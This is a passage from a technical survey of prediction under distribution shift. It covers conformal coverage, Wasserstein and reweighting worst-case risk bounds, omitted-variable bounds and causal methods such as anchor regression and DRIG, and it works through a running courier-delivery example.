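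Lee and colleagues tested coverage on people whose outcomes were recorded, deleting some outcomes by a rule that depended on the outcome itself. They ran 200 trials, each with 500 calibration and 500 test records. For British wages and a 90% target, their method covered 90.3% with a mean width of 1.42 on the log scale, while weighted conformal prediction without the instrument covered 86.8% with a width of 1.22. Both methods fell short for heights in an American health survey, where theirs covered 87.0% and the weighted method covered 84.7%.

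They then applied the method to the wages that were actually missing, where nobody can check coverage. The intervals had a width of 2.11 on the natural-log scale, so the upper end was about eight times the lower end. The method could use an estimated 91.0% of the wage distribution, barely above the 90% it needed.

### Coverage for every class

The user of a classifier may want the promised coverage in every class. Without test labels, a method that covers every class in both of Han and colleagues' indistinguishable test populations must return larger sets than necessary in at least one of them. People often try to protect each class by calibrating a separate threshold for it on training data. Han and colleagues compare this approach with a single shared threshold on several real shifts, with a coverage target of 90%.

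| Shift | Classes | Average coverage, shared | Worst class, shared → separate | Mean set size, shared → separate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filmed actions, new people | 60 | 88.1% | 69.9% → 77.2% | 3.85 → 4.74 |
| Filmed actions, other data set | 5 | 50.1% | 0.0% → 0.1% | 0.72 → 0.75 |
| Clip art to real images | 65 | 98.1% | 19.2% → 86.4% | 1.56 → 3.31 |
| Sketches to real images | 345 | 97.2% | 45.6% → 61.7% | 4.88 → 13.93 |

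Separate thresholds helped a lot in the third row and not at all in the second. In the last row, the worst class improved, but average coverage in the weakest tenth of classes fell from 86.9% to 78.0%. The thresholds don't show in advance which of these will happen.

Labelled test cases solve the problem, but many are needed. Han and colleagues' audit needs 74 labels per class before every threshold is finite, when it must guarantee 90% coverage for all 60 action classes at once with 95% confidence. With 79 labels per class, its sets were 4.4 times as large as those from ordinary calibration on test labels, which gives no such joint guarantee. With 149 labels per class, they were still 2.3 times as large. If labels arrive at random, rare classes increase the number needed. In a simulation with 345 classes, some ten times as common as others, an average of 91 labels per class still left 59%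 of the thresholds infinite.

### Target shift and small labelled samples

When the output causes the inputs, as a disease causes symptoms, label shift may be a better assumption than covariate shift. Label shift is called target shift when the output is a number. *Distribution-Free Prediction Sets for Regression under Target Shift* (Yi, Tang and Wang, 2025) uses weights that depend only on the output, w(y) = q(y)/p(y), where p and q are the output densities in training and testing. The method estimates w without test labels by matching the distribution of the weighted training inputs to that of the test inputs. This works only if different weights lead to different input distributions and every test output could also occur in training.

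If ŵ is the estimate, scaled to average 1 over the training outputs, the loss of coverage is at most

$$\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_P\big[\,|\hat w(Y)-w(Y)|\,\big].$$

An average error of 0.1 in the weights thus lowers coverage by at most 5 percentage points. In one simulation, the output had mean 0 in training and 1 in testing, with variance 1 in both, and the input was the output plus skewed noise. With 2,000 labelled training records and 1,000 unlabelled test inputs, the method's 90% sets had 89.9% coverage and an average length of 2.23. Ordinary conformal intervals were slightly longer, at 2.31, but had only 80.9% coverage.

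A few test labels can make the sets shorter. In a simulation with a curved input-output relation and 20 labelled test records, the sets of Yi and colleagues were about 48% shorter than conformal intervals based on those 20 records alone. As the number of test labels grew, this advantage shrank, and sometimes the conformal intervals were shorter.

Calibrating on test labels alone requires no assumption about how the populations differ. In the running example, an analyst could keep the old line x − 1/6 and calibrate it on 20 labelled records from [1,2]. The half-width would rise from 0.119 to about 1.9, and average coverage would return to above 90%. With so few records, coverage varies between calibration samples with a standard deviation of about 6 percentage points.

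## How can worst-case error be computed without knowing the true relation?

The squared-error risk of a linear rule depends only on a few averages of the inputs and outputs. If we can limit how far those averages may move, we can compute the rule's worst-case risk exactly, whatever the true relation f* is. The risk of other rules depends on more than these averages, so bounds for them need more information or are looser.

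### Risk from five averages

For a line b₀ + b₁x, expanding the square gives

$$R_Q = \mathbb{E}[Y^2] + b_1^2\,\mathbb{E}[X^2] + b_0^2 - 2b_1\mathbb{E}[XY] - 2b_0\mathbb{E}[Y] + 2b_0b_1\mathbb{E}[X],$$

with all averages taken under Q. The formula contains five averages and no f*. For the line x − 1/6 in the running example, it reproduces the risks of 1/180 on [0,1] and 241/180 on [1,2]. With more inputs, the risk also depends on the average product of each pair of inputs.

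Populations with different relations can share these averages. Suppose that in a second population the inputs are again uniform on [0,1], but the output is x − 1/6 plus noise with variance 1/180. All five averages are the same as for y = x², so every line has the same risk in both populations.

A set of possible averages therefore gives a worst case directly. If each of the five averages may differ from its training value by up to 0.01, the risk of x − 1/6 is highest when E[Y²], E[X²] and E[Y] rise by 0.01 and E[XY] and E[X] fall by 0.01. The risk is then 0.052, more than nine times the training risk. Even if y = x² still holds, some distribution of inputs reaches this bound, though it places some inputs outside [0,1].

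### Moving cases at a cost

Few people can say how far an average product might move, but it may be easier to limit how far individual cases move, which optimal transport distances measure. Suppose the courier's past trips were 2 km or 8 km, in equal shares, and future trips will be 3 km or 10 km, also in equal shares. Pairing 2 with 3 and 8 with 10 gives an average squared change of 2.5, while the opposite pairing gives 44.5. The optimal transport cost is the lowest average over all pairings, here 2.5. When the cost is a squared distance, the square root of this lowest average is called the Wasserstein distance of order two.

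Blanchet, Kang and Murthy (2016), in *Robust Wasserstein Profile Inference And Applications to Machine Learning*, consider all populations within a transport budget δ of the training data. In one version, changing an output has infinite cost, so each case keeps its output and only its input can move. This could happen if new mapping software measured the same trips differently. The worst-case risk of a linear rule with coefficients β is then

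$$\max_Q R_Q(\beta) = \Big(\sqrt{R_P(\beta)} + \sqrt{\delta}\,\|\beta\|\Big)^2.$$

With one input, the proof takes two steps. If a case has error e and its input moves by t, its new error is e − b₁t. The triangle inequality for root-mean-square values then gives

$$\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[(e-b_1t)^2]} \le \sqrt{\mathbb{E}[e^2]} + |b_1|\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[t^2]} \le \sqrt{R_P} + |b_1|\sqrt\delta.$$

Both inequalities become equalities if each input moves in proportion to the error on its case, in the direction that increases that error. The constant b₀ plays no part because moving an input doesn't change it.

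For the predictor x − 1/6 and a budget δ of 0.01 (so √δ = 0.1), the worst-case risk is (0.0745 + 0.1)², or about 0.03, compared with 0.0056 in training.

An analyst can also choose the rule with the lowest worst-case risk. If the cost of a move is the square of the largest change in any one input, the norm in the formula is the sum of the absolute coefficients. Minimising the worst case then means minimising

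$$\sqrt{R_P(\beta)} + \lambda\sum_j|\beta_j|, \qquad \lambda=\sqrt\delta.$$

Statisticians already knew this method as the square-root lasso and used it to keep coefficients small when there are many inputs. Blanchet and colleagues also interpret its penalty λ as the distance an adversary may move the inputs.

In the running example with λ = 0.1, the square-root lasso gives the line 0.905x − 0.119 and lowers the worst-case risk from 0.0305 to 0.0289. But on [1,2] this line has a risk of 1.57, compared with 1.34 for least squares. A flatter line is less sensitive to errors in the inputs, but it is further from a curve that keeps getting steeper. Once λ reaches 0.28, the best line is flat, so its prediction no longer depends on the input.

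### When the outputs move too

The shift to [1,2] is outside this set for any budget, because the outputs there run from 1 to 4 instead of from 0 to 1. The set contains few covariate shifts, because with y = x² the inputs can change without changing the distribution of outputs only if some of them switch sign. If all of them do, the inputs are uniform on [−1,0] and δ is 4/3. The bound is then 1.51, fairly close to the line's true risk of 1.34.

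When outputs may move as well as inputs, Blanchet and colleagues replace the norm of β with the norm of (−β, 1), which is √2 for a slope of 1. The cheapest way to turn the population on [0,1] into the one on [1,2] moves each input from x to x + 1 and each output from x² to (x + 1)². The average squared distance is

$$1 + \int_0^1(2x+1)^2dx = \tfrac{16}{3},$$

and the bound is (0.0745 + √2 × 2.309)², or about 11.2. The true risk is 1.34, so the bound is valid but more than eight times too high. It is this loose because the distance counts how far cases move but not in which direction. Here inputs and outputs rise together, as the line predicts they should, so the error at each case grows by only 2x. In the worst case, every case would move the same total distance at right angles to the line.

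Since a linear rule's risk depends only on averages and average products, the worst case can also be taken over a set of means and covariances. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) restates Gelbrich's result that the order-two Wasserstein distance between two populations is at least as large as a certain distance between their means and covariances. The set of populations whose means and covariances lie within a given distance of the training values, which *Mean-Covariance Robust Risk Measurement* (2021) studies, therefore contains the Wasserstein ball of that radius. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2019) points out that the worst-case risk over this set is an upper bound for the ball and can be computed from the training mean and covariance alone. For linear rules and squared error, the worst-case risks over the set and the ball are equal.

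### Comparing only the errors of linear rules

The training sample is some distance from the population P it came from. For a ball around the sample to contain P, its radius must be at least that distance, which can shrink as slowly as n^(−1/d) with n data points and d variables. At that rate, halving the radius with ten variables takes about a thousand times as much data. *Designing Ambiguity Sets for Distributionally Robust Optimization Using Structural Causal Optimal Transport* (2025) notes that this rate can't be improved in general, and instead uses an assumed causal model to narrow the set of distributions.

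Montiel Olea, Rush and colleagues (2022), in *The Out-of-Sample Prediction Error of the √LASSO and Related Estimators*, avoid the problem by ignoring differences between populations that no linear rule can detect. For each vector of coefficients γ, they compare the distribution of the errors Y − γ′X in the two populations. With the usual lasso penalty, their distance is

$$\widehat W(P,Q) = \sup_\gamma \frac{W_2\big(\text{errors of }\gamma\text{ under }P,\ \text{errors of }\gamma\text{ under }Q\big)}{1+\sum_j|\gamma_j|},$$

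where W₂ is the order-two Wasserstein distance between distributions of single numbers. The worst-case risk over all populations within δ is exactly

$$\Big(\sqrt{R_P(\beta)} + \delta\big(1+\textstyle\sum_j|\beta_j|\big)\Big)^2.$$

The square-root lasso also minimises this. The set contains the corresponding Wasserstein balls of the same radius and populations in which every input and the output have measurement errors of typical size up to δ.

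For bounded data, the radius needed to contain P now shrinks at least as fast as n^(−1/4), whatever the number of inputs. Halving it takes 16 times as much data, though more inputs still increase the constant in the finite-sample bound. If the test population lies within a further distance ε of P, then with high probability every linear rule satisfies

$$\sqrt{R_Q(\beta)} \le \sqrt{\text{training error}} + (\delta_n+\varepsilon)\big(1+\textstyle\sum_j|\beta_j|\big),$$

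where δₙ is the radius for n observations. Because this holds for all coefficients at once, the analyst may choose them after seeing the data.

The guarantee requires a large penalty. In simulations by Montiel Olea and colleagues, the recommended penalty could be more than ten times the usual one. With ten inputs, only one of which mattered, they calculate that the method would set every coefficient to zero until it had about 2,200 observations. At 2,500 observations, they tested the fitted rules on data shifted in the worst way their theory allows. The rule fitted with the larger penalty predicted better on these data, and its error stayed within the bound, while the error of the rule fitted with the usual penalty exceeded it. The test confirms the theory but doesn't measure how well the method predicts under shifts that weren't chosen to be harmful.

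With a single input, the new distance has no advantage. For the running example's shift to [1,2], the new distance is 2.08 instead of 2.31, but the formula multiplies it by 2 instead of √2, so the bound rises from 11.2 to 18.

### Reweighting for any prediction rule

Reweighting bounds apply to every rule, including neural networks. They consider test populations that make some training cases more common and others rarer, measuring the change by the distance ½E_P[(dQ/dP − 1)²], which Cauchois and colleagues used to protect coverage. If this distance is at most ρ, then for any rule g

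$$R_Q(g) \le R_P(g) + \sqrt{2\rho}\;\mathrm{SD}_P\big[(Y-g(X))^2\big].$$

The bound holds because the change in risk is the covariance between the density ratio and the squared error, and a covariance is at most the product of the two standard deviations. The analyst needs only the rule's errors on held-out data and a value for ρ. If outputs are noisy, the set of allowed distributions also includes changes in the input-output relation, since reweighting can give more weight to deliveries that took unusually long for their distance.

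In the running example, the squared error of x − 1/6 has a standard deviation of 0.0059, so the bound for ρ = 0.1 is 0.0082. For any ρ, the risk over this set is at most 1/36, the earlier limit for shifts inside [0,1], because reweighting can't create cases that never occur in training. Blanchet and colleagues give this restriction as a reason to prefer transport distances, which allow cases to move to values not seen in training.

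| Bound on the risk of x − 1/6 | Test inputs on [0.9,1] | Test inputs on [1,2] |
|---|---|---|
| True risk, for comparison | 0.015 | 1.34 |
| Reweighting | 0.023 | none |
| Transport of inputs and outputs | 1.49 | 11.2 |
| Errors of linear rules | 1.73 | 18.0 |

Each bound uses the exact distance between the two populations. Reweighting is much better when the test inputs stay inside the training support, but only transport gives a result outside it.

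### Certificates from a limited slope

Transport bounds also exist for non-linear rules, but they are harder to compute. Blanchet and colleagues use a duality theorem that replaces the search over populations with a search over a single price κ. The worst-case risk is

$$\min_{\kappa\ge0}\Big\{\kappa\delta + \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \sup_{x,y}\big[\text{loss}(x,y) - \kappa\cdot\text{cost of moving record } i \text{ to } (x,y)\big]\Big\}.$$

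For each record, the analyst has to find the shift that gives the largest error after subtracting a penalty for the distance moved. There is a formula for this when the prediction rule is linear, but for a neural network the search can be difficult.

We can bound the worst-case error without the search if the loss has a Lipschitz constant, a number L such that the loss changes by at most L when the inputs and outputs together move by one unit. Moving cases by r on average then raises the expected loss by at most Lr. According to *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, this bound is exact for certain logistic regression problems.

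Chen and Xia (2025), in *General and Estimable Learning Bound Unifying Covariate and Concept Shifts*, separate the contributions of the inputs and the relation. For absolute error and a rule with Lipschitz constant L, their bound is

$$\text{test error} \le \text{training error} + L\times(\text{distance the inputs move}) + (\text{difference between paired outputs}),$$

where the pairs come from the cheapest way of moving the inputs, apart from a small adjustment that makes the pairing unique. For the line x − 1/6 and the shift to [1,2], it gives 0.064 + 1 + 2 = 3.06, while the true average absolute error is 1.

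Chen and Xia tested their bound on data about how mutations affect the temperature at which enzymes lose stability. They trained a small neural network on one enzyme family and used it to predict the results for 179 others. The errors mostly lay just below the bound. But estimating the last term requires labelled test cases, and someone who has those can measure the test error directly. The bound is more useful for diagnosis, since it shows whether the change in the inputs or the change in the relation contributed more.

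Some authors assume covariate shift in the hope of not needing test labels. *Certified Learning Under Distribution Shift* (Gokavarapu, Gadde and colleagues, 2026) states that the error then grows by at most the distance the inputs move, times the Lipschitz constants of the rule and the loss. This theorem is false because it leaves out how much f* changes between inputs. Its proof treats the outputs at two different inputs as if they had the same distribution.

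A constant rule shows the mistake. Its Lipschitz constant is zero, so the theorem would guarantee the same error after every covariate shift. Suppose the rule always predicts 1/3 in the running example, and the loss is the absolute error, capped at 1 because the theorem requires a bounded loss. The average loss is 0.26 on [0,1] but 0.97 on [1,2].

The argument works if the slope of f* is also limited. Without noise, the absolute error then grows by at most the distance the inputs move times the sum of the Lipschitz constants of the predictor and f*. In the running example, these constants on [0,2] are 1 for the line and 4 for x², so the bound is 5.06. This kind of certificate must therefore assume covariate shift and a limit on the unknown relation, similar to the limit on a derivative in the extrapolation bounds.

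### Causes missing from the data

Covariate shift may hold only after accounting for variables that nobody recorded. *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift* (Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael, 2026) bounds the resulting error. In its setting, a method can adjust only for the differences between two collections of text that a numerical representation of the text captures. It cannot adjust for information that the representation loses or for facts outside the text, such as who wrote it.

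Let R_adj be the estimate of the test risk after adjusting for the recorded variables, for example by importance weighting. With unlimited data, it differs from the true risk by exactly the average product of two gaps. One is the gap between the expected loss given all variables and given only the recorded ones, and the other is the same gap for the density ratio. This gives

$$R_Q \le R_{\text{adj}} + \rho\,C_Y\,C_D\,\sigma\,\nu.$$

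The data determine σ, the typical error in predicting the loss from recorded variables, and ν, the root-mean-square density ratio of those variables. The analyst must supply the other three factors. C_Y² is the share of the unexplained variation in loss that the omitted variables would explain, C_D² is the proportion by which they would raise the mean squared density ratio, and ρ is the absolute correlation between the two gaps.

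Suppose all the courier's trips are 8 km long, and the squared error of its quotes is 10 at night and 90 by day. In the past, 80% of trips were at night, but in future only 20% will be. The distances haven't changed, so adjusting for distance leaves the estimated risk at 26, while the true risk will be 74. In the formula, σ is 32, C_D is 1.5 and the other factors are 1, so the bound is 26 + 48 = 74, which equals the true risk. But a firm that never recorded the hour wouldn't know that C_D is 1.5. If it guessed 0.5, it would get a bound of 42, which is below the true risk.

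Lin and colleagues suggest leaving out recorded variables, measuring how much they matter, and using the result as a guide to how much the missing variables matter. This assumes that the missing variables are about as important as the recorded ones.

The study tested OpenAI's language model GPT-4.1 on competition mathematics problems and on altered versions of them. The standard adjustment overestimated the model's performance on the altered problems, especially where the alteration changed the reasoning needed. Matching the actual results required assuming much stronger omitted variables for those problems than for problems with only superficial changes. This part of the study needed labelled test problems, so it measured the strength of the omitted variables after the results were known.

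In other experiments, they trained models to minimise the bound itself. For product reviews with artificial labels, where they knew which variables were missing, the advantage over standard adjustment grew with the strength of the missing variables. On two data sets with real labels, one about emotion and the other about hate speech, performance improved as they assumed stronger omitted variables, then declined. It peaked when the product ρC_YC_D was about 0.8 for emotion and 0.06 for hate speech, so the best value for one data set would have been badly wrong for the other. The method also requires the density ratio for all variables, recorded or not, to be finite.

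### Who chooses the radius?

One objection to worst-case bounds is that nobody knows the right radius, and I think this is largely right. The radius is an assumption about the future, and training data from a single population can't replace it. If the radius is too small, the test population may lie outside the set, and if it is too large, the best rule may ignore the inputs.

Statistical formulas for the radius usually account for sampling error, not distribution shift. Blanchet and colleagues choose the smallest radius for which, with a stated confidence, the true coefficients are the best ones for some population in the set. The resulting penalty shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, but a real shift doesn't get smaller when the firm collects more old records.

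Li, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts*, analyse a radius that doesn't shrink. Their bound on the excess risk under Q includes one term proportional to the distance between Q and the nearest population in the set, and another that grows with the radius. A larger radius lowers the first term until the set contains Q, and after that it only increases the bound. They conclude that choosing the radius well requires some information about the shift, such as its size or direction.

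If the analyst knows the size of the shift but not its direction, Li and colleagues favour a worst-case method with a matching radius. Robust satisficing can do better if the analyst knows the direction but may badly underestimate the size. This method replaces the radius with a tolerable loss on the training population, then looks for the rule whose loss rises above that level most slowly as the test population moves away from it.

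In the running example, suppose only inputs move and the analyst accepts a typical training error of 0.1 instead of the minimum of 0.075. The flattest line with that error has a slope of 0.77. Its typical error exceeds 0.1 by at most 0.77 for each unit the inputs move, while the least-squares line's error can grow by 1 per unit. A manager may find it easier to choose a tolerable error than a radius, though the choice still determines how much protection the rule gives.

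Past data can also guide the choice of radius. *Calibrating Ambiguity Set via Diagnostic Transport for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) selects a radius by checking how often the computed worst-case loss is at least as large as the actual average loss in batches of data. *Learning Predictive Ambiguity Sets for Decision-Focused Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) trains a model to predict a high quantile of the next forecast error and uses it as a starting point for the radius. For the 90% quantile, its loss function penalises a radius that is too small nine times as heavily as one too large by the same amount. Both approaches depend on future shifts resembling those in the data.

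One can also reverse the calculation to find the largest shift at which a rule's risk stays below a chosen limit. In the running example, the line x − 1/6 keeps the risk below 0.04 as long as outputs stay fixed and the root-mean-square change in inputs is at most 0.125. For the courier, the largest shift would be a distance in kilometres, which a dispatcher could compare with the mapping software's known errors.

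## What does an assumed causal structure add?

The worst-case bounds in the previous section assume a limit on how far the test population can move, but they must allow for movement in any direction, including the most harmful one. An analyst who knows which mechanisms stay fixed can rule out many of these directions, and can sometimes predict well in populations arbitrarily far from the training data. This guarantee holds only if the assumptions about the mechanisms are correct.

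### Equations that stay fixed

The earlier equations for distance and delivery time form a structural causal model, in which each variable depends on its direct causes and noise. An intervention replaces one of the equations. A hidden confounder is an unrecorded variable, such as the hour of the day, that affects both the input and the output. Because an intervention can change the relationship between distance and hour, the covariate shift assumption can fail even when the mechanism that produces delivery times stays the same.

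Some of the causal arrows in the equations can be wrong, because Christiansen and colleagues use the equations only to generate the training and test populations. Any system that produces the same populations will do. Suppose one input is the fuel a van used, which is an effect of the delivery time, and the firm switches to a gauge that reads higher. One can rewrite fuel as a function of distance and the noise in delivery time, and that noise then acts as the hidden confounder. Their results don't cover interventions that act directly on the output, such as a bridge closure.

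A small linear case shows what is at stake:

$$X = A + \eta, \qquad Y = X + \xi.$$

The causal slope is 1. Both noises have mean 0 and variance 1, and a hidden confounder gives them a covariance of 0.5. A is an outside shift, independent of the noises, with average square s. A rule that predicts bX has risk

$$R_s(b) = (1-b)^2(1+s) + (1-b) + 1.$$

Without a shift, least squares gives a slope of 1.5, because large inputs tend to come with a positive ξ. If the shift has mean square s, the best slope is 1 + 0.5/(1 + s), or 1.05 when s = 9.

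| Slope | Risk at s = 0 | Risk at s = 9 | Risk at s = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 (least squares without a shift) | 0.75 | 3.0 | 25.75 |
| 1.05 (best for s = 9) | 0.953 | 0.975 | 1.203 |
| 1 (causal) | 1 | 1 | 1 |

### When is the causal function the best worst-case predictor?

Interventions on the inputs don't change ξ, the error of the causal function f, so f has the same risk, Var(ξ), under all of them. Suppose at least one possible intervention makes the inputs independent of the hidden causes, as when a dispatcher assigns addresses at random. Under that intervention the inputs carry no information about ξ, so no rule has a risk below Var(ξ). Christiansen and colleagues conclude that f then has the lowest possible worst-case risk, whatever other interventions are possible. This holds even if f is nonlinear.

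When f is linear and the inputs can vary without limit in every direction, f is still the unique best linear rule if every intervention preserves the hidden link. In the small case, the risk of any slope other than 1 grows without bound as s increases.

When shifts are limited, another rule can have a lower worst-case risk than f, but its predictions can't be far from those of f. Let g be a rule whose worst-case risk is no higher than that of f. The gap between the predictions of f and g equals the difference between their errors, and each error has a root-mean-square size of at most the standard deviation of ξ. The average squared gap is therefore at most 4Var(ξ) under every intervention. In the small case this limit is 4, and the average squared gap between the predictions of the rules with slopes 1.05 and 1 is only 0.025 at s = 9.

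Beating f also requires knowing the limit on the shifts. The rule built for an assumed set of interventions does at least as well as f in the worst case if the real interventions all belong to that set, but it may do worse if they go beyond it. The slope 1.05 has lower risk than the causal slope up to s = 19 and higher risk after that. Its risk is 2.5% lower at s = 9 and 20% higher at s = 100. Someone with only a vague idea of the largest plausible shift might reasonably give up the small gain.

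### Looking for the causes

The economist Trygve Haavelmo realised in 1943 that the relation between an output and its direct causes stays the same when an intervention changes something else. *Invariance, Causality and Robustness* (Bühlmann, 2018) reviews invariant causal prediction, a method that works in the opposite direction, from a stable relation to the direct causes. It needs data from several known environments, such as depots or years. For each subset of the inputs, it tests whether the distribution of the output given those inputs is the same in every environment, and it keeps only the inputs that appear in every subset that passes. If the subsets {distance, hour} and {distance, hour, weight} pass and no others do, it keeps distance and hour.

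With tests at the 5% level, the inputs the method keeps are all direct causes with probability at least 95%, assuming that no hidden variable confounds the relation and that the environments don't act directly on the output. The guarantee doesn't limit how many direct causes the method misses. If the environments hardly differ, even the empty subset passes, and the method keeps no inputs.

Without environments, an analyst can sometimes reduce the bias from hidden causes by using many inputs. Bühlmann and Ćevid (2020), in *Deconfounding and Causal Regularization for Stability and External Validity*, point out that when a hidden cause affects all the inputs, its bias is spread across their coefficients, so each coefficient has only a small bias. Suppose a hidden variable with variance 1 adds its value to the output and to each of 100 inputs, and each input also has its own noise of variance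 1. Each least-squares coefficient is then off by 1/101. If the inputs later shift independently, each with variance 9, the risk rises by 0.09. But if they all shift by 3 together, the small biases add up and the risk rises by 8.8, so using many inputs protects only against shifts that don't resemble the effect of the hidden cause.

Their Trim transform is meant to remove the remaining bias. It finds the directions in which the inputs vary most strongly together, where a shared hidden cause would show, and shrinks the variation there to a typical level. The method then fits a lasso to the transformed data. The lasso converges to the causal coefficients as fast as it would without confounding if the hidden causes affect many inputs, few inputs affect the output, and there are at least as many inputs as records. With more records than inputs, ordinary least squares gives the same estimate with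 or without the transform.

### Anchor regression

Rothenhäusler and co-authors proposed anchor regression in 2018 as a compromise between least squares and the causal slope. It uses the environments in the training data as a guide to future shifts. For a linear rule with coefficients b, let μ_e(b) be the mean error in environment e, σ_e²(b) the variance of the error within it, and w_e its share of the data. The method minimises

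$$\sum_e w_e\,\sigma_e^2(b) + \gamma\sum_e w_e\,\mu_e(b)^2.$$

With γ = 1 this is ordinary least squares. A larger γ penalises rules whose predictions are too high in some environments and too low in others. As γ grows without limit, the method approaches instrumental-variable regression, which is used to find a rule whose errors can't be predicted from the environment.

Under a linear causal model, this objective exactly equals the worst-case risk over a set of possible test populations. The set contains every shift v whose squared size in each direction is at most γ times the average squared size of the training shifts in that direction. It therefore excludes shifts in directions where the training data had none, whereas a transport ball allows movement in all directions.

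For the proof, let each environment add a shift to the equations of a linear system. Solving the equations makes every variable a weighted sum of the noise ε and the shift v, and the error of a linear rule is another such sum:

$$Y - b'X = w'(\varepsilon + v).$$

The weights w depend on b but not on v. Because the noise has mean zero and is uncorrelated with the shift, the risk is the average of (w′ε)² plus (w′v)². In training, the first term is the average variance within environments, and w′v is the mean error in the environment with shift v. The largest value of (w′v)² over the set is γ times the average squared mean error in training, so the worst-case risk equals the objective.

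The formula for the error relies on linearity, so doubling a shift doubles the mean error it causes. If the equations are nonlinear, the errors under small shifts don't determine the errors under large ones.

In the small case, suppose the training data come from two equally common environments with A = 1 and A = −1. Pooled least squares gives a slope of 1.25. Anchor regression with γ = 9 gives a slope of 1.05. The minimum of its objective is 0.975, which is the risk at s = 9. The analyst doesn't have to know the causal slope or the covariance of the noises.

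The environments may also affect the output directly, which an instrument must not do. Suppose the second equation is Y = X + 0.2A + ξ. With a very large γ, anchor regression now gives a slope of 1.2, whose risk is 0.84 for every shift. The risk of the causal slope is higher, at 1 + 0.04s. Anchor regression therefore predicts better under shift, but its coefficient no longer measures a causal effect.

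Choosing γ is like choosing the radius of a worst-case set. If all variables are jointly Gaussian, minimising the objective also minimises a quantile of the risk across environments, and γ determines which quantile. For γ = 3.84 it is the risk that only 5% of environments exceed, and for γ = 9 only 0.3%. This interpretation helps if future environments come from the same distribution as the past ones, but it doesn't show how much stronger future shifts will be.

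Environments with few records limit the protection further. An average error over n records has an expected square of μ² + σ²/n, so the penalty also includes noise. Londschien (2026), in *CVaR anchor regression protects against rare shifts*, calculates that with n records per environment, even an infinite γ protects only as much as γ = n. With ten records per environment, the slope in the small case can't get closer to 1 than about 1.045, even with thousands of environments.

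### Shifts in variance and rare shifts

Anchor regression ignores environments that differ only in how much their inputs vary. Distributional robustness via invariant gradients (DRIG), a method by Shen, Bühlmann and Taeb, uses these differences as well. It requires a reference environment, which carries the number 0 here. Sola, Bühlmann and Shen (2025), in *Causality-Inspired Robustness for Nonlinear Models via Representation Learning*, give its objective as

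$$R_0(b) + \gamma\sum_e w_e\,\big[R_e(b)-R_0(b)\big],$$

where R_e(b) is the whole risk in environment e. Under linear equations with additive shifts, this too is exactly a worst-case risk, over shifts whose average squares and products stay within γ times the differences observed in training.

In the small case, suppose half the training data is unshifted and the other half has shifts with mean 0 and variance 1. Every linear rule has a mean error of zero in both halves, so anchor regression returns the pooled least-squares slope of 1.33 for every γ. DRIG with γ = 18 returns 1.05.

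Both methods have trouble with rare shifts because they average over environments. Londschien replaces the average squared mean error with its average over the worst share α of the data, called the conditional value at risk (CVaR). Under linear equations, the result again equals the worst-case risk over a set of shifts. When α is no larger than the smallest environment's share of the data, this set contains the training shifts, their mirror images and everything in between, all multiplied by √γ.

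In one of Londschien's examples, hidden causes affect the two inputs and the output. In 90% of the data the first input shifts by 1 up or down, and in the other 10% the second shifts by 3. The average squared shift is 0.9 for each input, so anchor regression needs γ = 10 to cover the rare shift. It then also protects against shifts of 3 in the first input, which never occur in the data. The CVaR version with α = 0.1 covers the rare shift with γ = 1. The risks are calculated from the example's equations.

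| Method | Coefficients | Risk, common shifts | Risk, rare shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled least squares | 0.34, 0.34 | 3.22 | 3.17 |
| Anchor regression, γ = 10 | 0.09, 0.09 | 3.68 | 2.74 |
| CVaR version, γ = 1, α = 0.1 | 0.41, 0.14 | 3.45 | 2.45 |

The CVaR version does better than anchor regression on both kinds of data. But its worst-case risk according to the theorem is 3.35, which is lower than its actual risk of 3.45 under common shifts. The theorem uses the average noise over all environments, and the common environments are noisier than average. Londschien uses the average deliberately, because a method that minimised the largest total risk would give noisy environments more weight even when no rule could reduce their noise. The same difficulty led Agarwal and Zhang to use excess risk.

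If the shifts have a Gaussian or another elliptical distribution, the CVaR version is anchor regression with a larger γ and more sampling variation, so ordinary anchor regression is preferable. In Londschien's three simulated examples, where the shifts were not elliptical or the working model was wrong, a smaller α gave lower risk once there were about 1,000 records.

Londschien also predicted the cost of New York taxi rides, using about 6 million trips from July 2019 for training and 202,790 trips from April 2020, during the pandemic, for testing. The 261 pickup zones were the environments. Lowering α and γ together reduced the average error in the worst tenth of zones while the overall error stayed about the same. This also happened with boosted trees and neural networks, which the theorem does not cover.

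### When the training shifts don't determine the worst case

The methods above can compute a worst-case risk because they consider only shifts in directions that the training data contain. In *Achievable distributional robustness when the robust risk is only partially identified*, Kostin, Gnecco and Yang (2025) ask what the best possible method can guarantee when shifts may also occur in new directions.

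Suppose all training data in the small case are unshifted. They show a least-squares slope of 1.5 and a remaining risk of 0.75. A causal slope of 1 with a noise covariance of 0.5 explains this, but so does a causal slope of 1.5 without confounding, or a slope of −2 with strong confounding. Kostin and colleagues therefore assume a cap on the size of the causal coefficients. With a cap of 2 and shifts of average square up to 9, the highest risk of a slope b over everything that fits the training data is

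$$9\,(2+|b|)^2 + (b-1.5)^2 + 0.75.$$

This is 111 for the least-squares slope, 82 for the slope 1 and 39 for the slope 0. The slope 0, which ignores the input, gives the best guarantee, even though the true causal slope is 1. Anchor regression returns the least-squares slope because the training data contain no shifts.

An analyst who knows that the causal slope lies between 0 and 2 should choose the slope 1, and the highest possible risk then falls from 39 to 10. Ruling out negative slopes is plausible in the courier example, since few people would expect a longer distance by itself to make a trip quicker.

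Kostin and colleagues show that, with several inputs, the best rule combines both approaches. It adjusts to shifts in the directions seen in training. If shifts in new directions can be large, it gives those directions no weight, and if the shifts are smaller, it gives them partial weight. Anchor regression is optimal only in the limit as the new shifts shrink to zero. For large new shifts, every method's worst-case risk grows in proportion to the average squared shift, but faster for anchor regression and least squares than for the best rule.

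They tested this on measurements of gene activity in single cells. They predicted the activity of each of 28 genes from the three genes most correlated with it. The training data combined untreated cells with cells in which researchers had switched off one of those three genes. The test data contained different proportions of cells in which one of the other two was switched off. When the test data contained only the intervention seen in training, anchor regression and DRIG predicted best. When some cells came from a new intervention, both did worse than least squares, and the larger the share of such cells, the worse they did relative to the rule built for unseen directions.

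That rule's error also stayed relatively stable as the shifts became stronger. The experiment matters because in practice an analyst rarely knows whether the next shift will resemble the earlier ones, so a possible change in the population is not enough reason to choose anchor regression.

### What survives if the linear structure is wrong?
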